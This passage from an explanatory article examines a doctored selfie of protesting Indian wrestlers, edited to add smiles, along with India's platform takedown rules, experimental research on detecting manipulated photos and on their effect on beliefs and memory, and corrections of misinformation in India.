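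These duties fall on "intermediaries", meaning companies that handle other people's content. It is uncertain whether an app like FaceApp is one. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, says the government told Parliament in July that whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on what it does. X, formerly Twitter, clearly falls under the rules. Freshfields lists it among the large platforms that must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. Many people who shared the edited photo could have answered "no" in good faith because they had found it on someone else's account. The platform would then have had to rely on a detector to identify a few altered faces.

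Even under the current rules, removal would probably have come too late to stop the first wave of posts. Platforms now have three hours instead of 36 to take down unlawful content, but Freshfields explains that this period starts with a court order or a government notice. Complaints from the people in a picture have separate deadlines. Freshfields says platforms must deal with "artificially morphed images" within two hours, while Nishith Desai Associates describes that deadline as one for sexually explicit content, including sexually explicit morphed images. Other complaints about content concerning an individual have a 36-hour limit. If Sangeeta, or somebody acting for her, had complained at 7:26 pm on 28 May, when Bajrang Punia posted his warning, the two-hour deadline would have expired at 9:26 pm, more than seven hours after the first known edited copy appeared. The 36-hour deadline would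 have expired on the morning of 30 May, after Alt News and BOOM had published their fact-checks.

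## What experiments show about altered photos and corrections

None of the fact-checks or news reports on the edited photo measured whether it changed anyone's opinion of the wrestlers. View counts do not show what viewers thought. Measuring the photo's effect properly would have required showing it to one randomly chosen group and the original selfie to another, then surveying both.

A 2023 article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, argued that edited pictures like the one of the wrestlers do damage. It described them as designed to confuse people about protests and to play down police violence. According to the article, the protest movement has already been harmed by the time fact-checkers debunk a fake, and people's existing beliefs make them reluctant to accept the facts. The article gave no figures for the wrestlers' photo, and its claim about motive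 is hard to check while nobody knows who made the edit. Researchers have used other pictures to test whether viewers notice such edits, whether the edits change beliefs, and whether corrections work.

### Spotting an altered face

In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (2017), Nightingale, Wade and Watson reported two online experiments. The BBC later consulted Sophie Nightingale about the selfie. In the first experiment, 707 people each looked at ten photos, half of them altered, and said whether they thought each had been changed. They recognised 60% of the altered photos and correctly accepted 72% of the originals. Guessing would have scored 50% on both. In the second, 659 people looked at a new set and correctly judged 65% of the altered photos and 58% of the originals.

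The higher score on altered photos in the second experiment does not mean that those people were better at spotting edits. Psychologists separate skill from suspicion with a measure called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of altered photos that people call altered, *F* is the share of originals they wrongly call altered, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A *d′* of zero means people cannot tell altered photos from originals. It was 0.80 in the first experiment and 0.56 in the second, so the second group had become more willing to call any photo fake, including real ones.

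The edits most like an added smile were those Nightingale and colleagues called airbrushing, such as whitening teeth and removing wrinkles. In the first experiment, people missed these more often than physically impossible changes, such as shadows that fall in conflicting directions. An added smile is also physically possible, but a smile filter reshapes much of the face, and people were better at locating edits that changed the picture more.

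Newer studies give similar or worse results. In *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) tested 268 people on 32 pictures each. Those without help classified an average of 18 correctly, or 56%. Telling people after each answer whether they were right raised the average to 22, but it made no significant difference for subtle touch-ups unless they also got a short lesson.

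Edits made with generative AI seem to be harder still to spot. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from 12,500 players of an online quiz in August 2024. The players were right 62% of the time overall, but less than half the time on real photos in which AI had replaced one element. In *SAGI* (2025), 42 people judged photos with AI-altered regions. They were right 69% of the time, but only 35% of the time on edits that the researchers' method had classed as deceptive. Neither result transfers directly to the selfie, because most of these edits replaced objects and the quiz players did best on pictures of people.

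People can also look straight at an edit and miss it. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, tracked the gaze of 59 people through their webcams while they judged whether AI had modified a series of photos. They recognised only about half of the edited ones. They looked longer at large edits, but their judgement depended most on whether the new object made sense in the scene. The odds of a correct answer were roughly twice as high for implausible edits, such as a toaster in place of a dog, as for plausible ones, such as a cat in its place. The same pattern held when Deng counted only the cases in which the person had looked at the edited area. People usually smile in selfies, so an added smile is very plausible, although the police bus should have made some viewers question it.

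Nearly all these participants knew that some of the pictures were fake, and those in the first experiment by Nightingale and colleagues typically spent about 30 seconds on each photo. People scrolling through Twitter had no such warning and probably looked for less time. An eyewitness study, *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, used photoshopped faces in line-ups without warning participants, and only 19% mentioned editing when asked whether they had noticed anything about the faces. Unlike people in a laboratory, Twitter users could open the replies and might find the original selfie there. Given these experiments, many viewers probably took the smiles for real, but the results can't be used to estimate what percentage did.

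### What a doctored photo does to beliefs

*Changing History* (Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on doctored protest photos. According to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007), 299 people viewed original or doctored photos of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest in Beijing and a 2003 anti-war march in Rome. Those who saw the altered Beijing photo estimated that more people had taken part. The altered Rome photo suggested violence at a peaceful march. People who saw it remembered more confrontation, damage and injuries, and said they were less inclined to join future protests.

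That last result comes closest to supporting The Conversation's claim, because it shows an altered picture weakening support for protest in general. But the altered Rome photo made a calm event look violent, which might discredit protesters by making them seem dangerous. The edited selfie made a frightening event look cheerful, which might also discredit protesters by making them seem insincere, but the Rome experiment does not show that it does.

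Nash (2017) later ran three similar experiments in Britain, reported in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*. The first, with 203 adults, used a photo of a runner carrying the Olympic torch in 2012. A graphic artist added protest placards and riot police and changed the runner's face from jubilant to worried. One group saw the genuine photo, another saw the doctored one, and a third saw the doctored one with a notice in the corner that read "This image has been Photoshopped". Compared with the first group, both groups that saw the doctored photo estimated that more of the spectators had been protesters and thought the event had gone less smoothly. The notice made no significant difference, although 27 of 32 people in a separate check could recall roughly what it said.

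The other two experiments, with 174 and 217 people, used a photo of the 2011 royal wedding with added protesters. Some participants saw a deliberately clumsy fake, in which a police motorcycle had no front wheel. Even this fake raised their estimates of how many protesters had been there. When Nash combined all three experiments, the believable and the unbelievable fakes each had a medium-sized effect on those estimates. The effect looked somewhat smaller for the unbelievable fakes, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

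Nash found that the fakes had less influence on everything else. They did not reliably change people's willingness to attend or protest at a similar event, so Nash did not replicate the shift in intentions that Sacchi and colleagues reported. The beliefs that changed most were about what the doctored photos literally showed, namely protesters. This suggests that the edited selfie could easily have persuaded people that the wrestlers were in good spirits on the bus. Concluding that their protest was a sham took a further inference, which the "toolkit" captions supplied. Text played a similar role in an earlier American experiment that Nash describes, which used a fake photo of George W. Bush on holiday with a baseball player. The picture was politically damaging only because the text placed the holiday just after Hurricane Katrina.

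None of these experiments tests a change of expression alone, since the torch runner's worried face appeared together with riot police and placards. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, come closer. They showed 200 Americans 24 ordinary photos, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set. For one group of 50, AI had altered half of these, in one case by changing a woman's expression. The participants then answered questions about the originals, such as whether they remembered the bride smiling. This group gave false answers about the altered pictures 31% of the time, compared with 19% for a group that saw the same unedited photos twice. The pictures were labelled "AI-enhanced image", with no indication of what had changed.

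The altered picture affected what participants remembered even though they had seen the real one only minutes earlier. So some people who saw the original selfie on the afternoon of 28 May may later have remembered the wrestlers smiling. But the study measured memory for details, not sympathy for the people in the pictures, and it does not report results for the changed expression separately from the other edits.

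### Corrections in India

The notice and the label in these experiments were weak corrections because neither showed nor described the unaltered picture. The fact-checkers showed the original selfie beside the edited photo and named the app that had produced the smiles. That should have worked better, though none of the experiments tested a side-by-side comparison.

The most relevant Indian evidence comes from *'I Don't Think That's True, Bro!' Social corrections of misinformation in India*, in which Badrinathan and Chauchard report an online experiment with about 5,100 people. The experiment tested corrections from other users, which matter in India because many rumours travel through encrypted chats that fact-checkers cannot see. These corrections substantially reduced belief in false claims, including claims tied to people's group identities, and party loyalty did not systematically weaken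 the effect. The result is evidence against The Conversation's suggestion that existing beliefs prevent corrections from working, or at least against applying it to India without qualification.

Badrinathan and Chauchard also found that whether a correction appeared at all mattered more than how sophisticated it was. If so, the side-by-side comparisons that Bajrang Punia and others posted on the first evening may have done much of the correcting before the full fact-checks came out.

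Training people to check for themselves has been less successful. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan tested an hour of in-person teaching in a field experiment with 1,224 people during the 2019 election campaign. According to Political Science Now, the experiment took place in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, and the lesson included reverse image search. On average the lesson did not significantly improve people's ability to identify misinformation. BJP supporters who took it became worse at identifying false stories that suited their side.

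The two experiments differ on party loyalty, perhaps because a correction gives people the answer, while training leaves them to work it out, and they can use their new skills selectively to defend what they already think. The experiment on corrections is the better guide to this case, because most people who learned that the wrestlers' smiles were fake probably read it in somebody's post. Party may still affect who believes a falsehood in the first place. In *Religious Messaging Against Covid-19 Misinformation*, Badrinathan and Chauchard write that Indians who support religious nationalist parties are more likely to believe false claims about covid. BJP supporters may likewise have been readier to believe the smiles were real, although a covid rumour differs from a picture of a protest.

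These results are hard to apply to the selfie, mainly because experiments deliver the correction to everyone assigned to receive it, while many people who saw the edited photo on Twitter may never have seen a correction. If a correction reached one in five of the people who believed a fake and persuaded half of those it reached, 90% of the original believers would still believe the fake. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has published real ones for the edited photo.

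Delay also matters because a correction the next day can still change a person's mind but cannot undo what that person has already said or passed on. In that limited sense, The Conversation was right that some harm comes before the debunking. How much harm this photo did is unknown, because nobody measured its effects. As the article acknowledged, the wrestlers were better placed than most protesters to answer a fake, because well-known athletes with large followings supported them.

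### Later cases

The Indian fact-checking site Alt News checked 39 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up from seven in 2024, according to its *Year in review* (2026). In ten of the 39 cases, parties, politicians or news organisations had presented the material as real. For example, several news outlets ran a doctored photo that placed the man who had attacked Delhi's chief minister beside a politician from the rival Aam Aadmi Party. The count reflects what Alt News chose to investigate, so it is a poor guide to how common such fakes are. But politicians and journalists were still among the people spreading them, as they were in May 2023.

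In January 2026 the White House posted a photo of a protester's arrest that had been altered to make her look distressed, whereas the Phogats' photo had been altered to make them smile. Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, had earlier posted a picture of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a Minnesota church against immigration enforcement. Her expression in that picture was neutral, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. The White House version looked the same except for her distressed expression and the tears running down her face. It appeared half an hour after Noem's post and did not disclose the change, according to Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*.

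Here the original came from a member of the same government, so journalists could immediately compare the two versions. It was harder to establish how the photo had been edited. The Intercept (2026) reported that Google's SynthID check first indicated that Google's AI tools had been used, but later tests produced different results. Fortune (2026) reported that Levy Armstrong released a video of the arrest the next day.

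The wrestlers' critics offered the smiling photo as evidence, whereas the White House treated its picture as a joke. An official answered the criticism with "The memes will continue", according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. Proving that a picture was edited is a weaker reply to someone who doesn't insist it is real. The clumsy royal wedding fakes suggest that a picture can still influence people who know it is fake.
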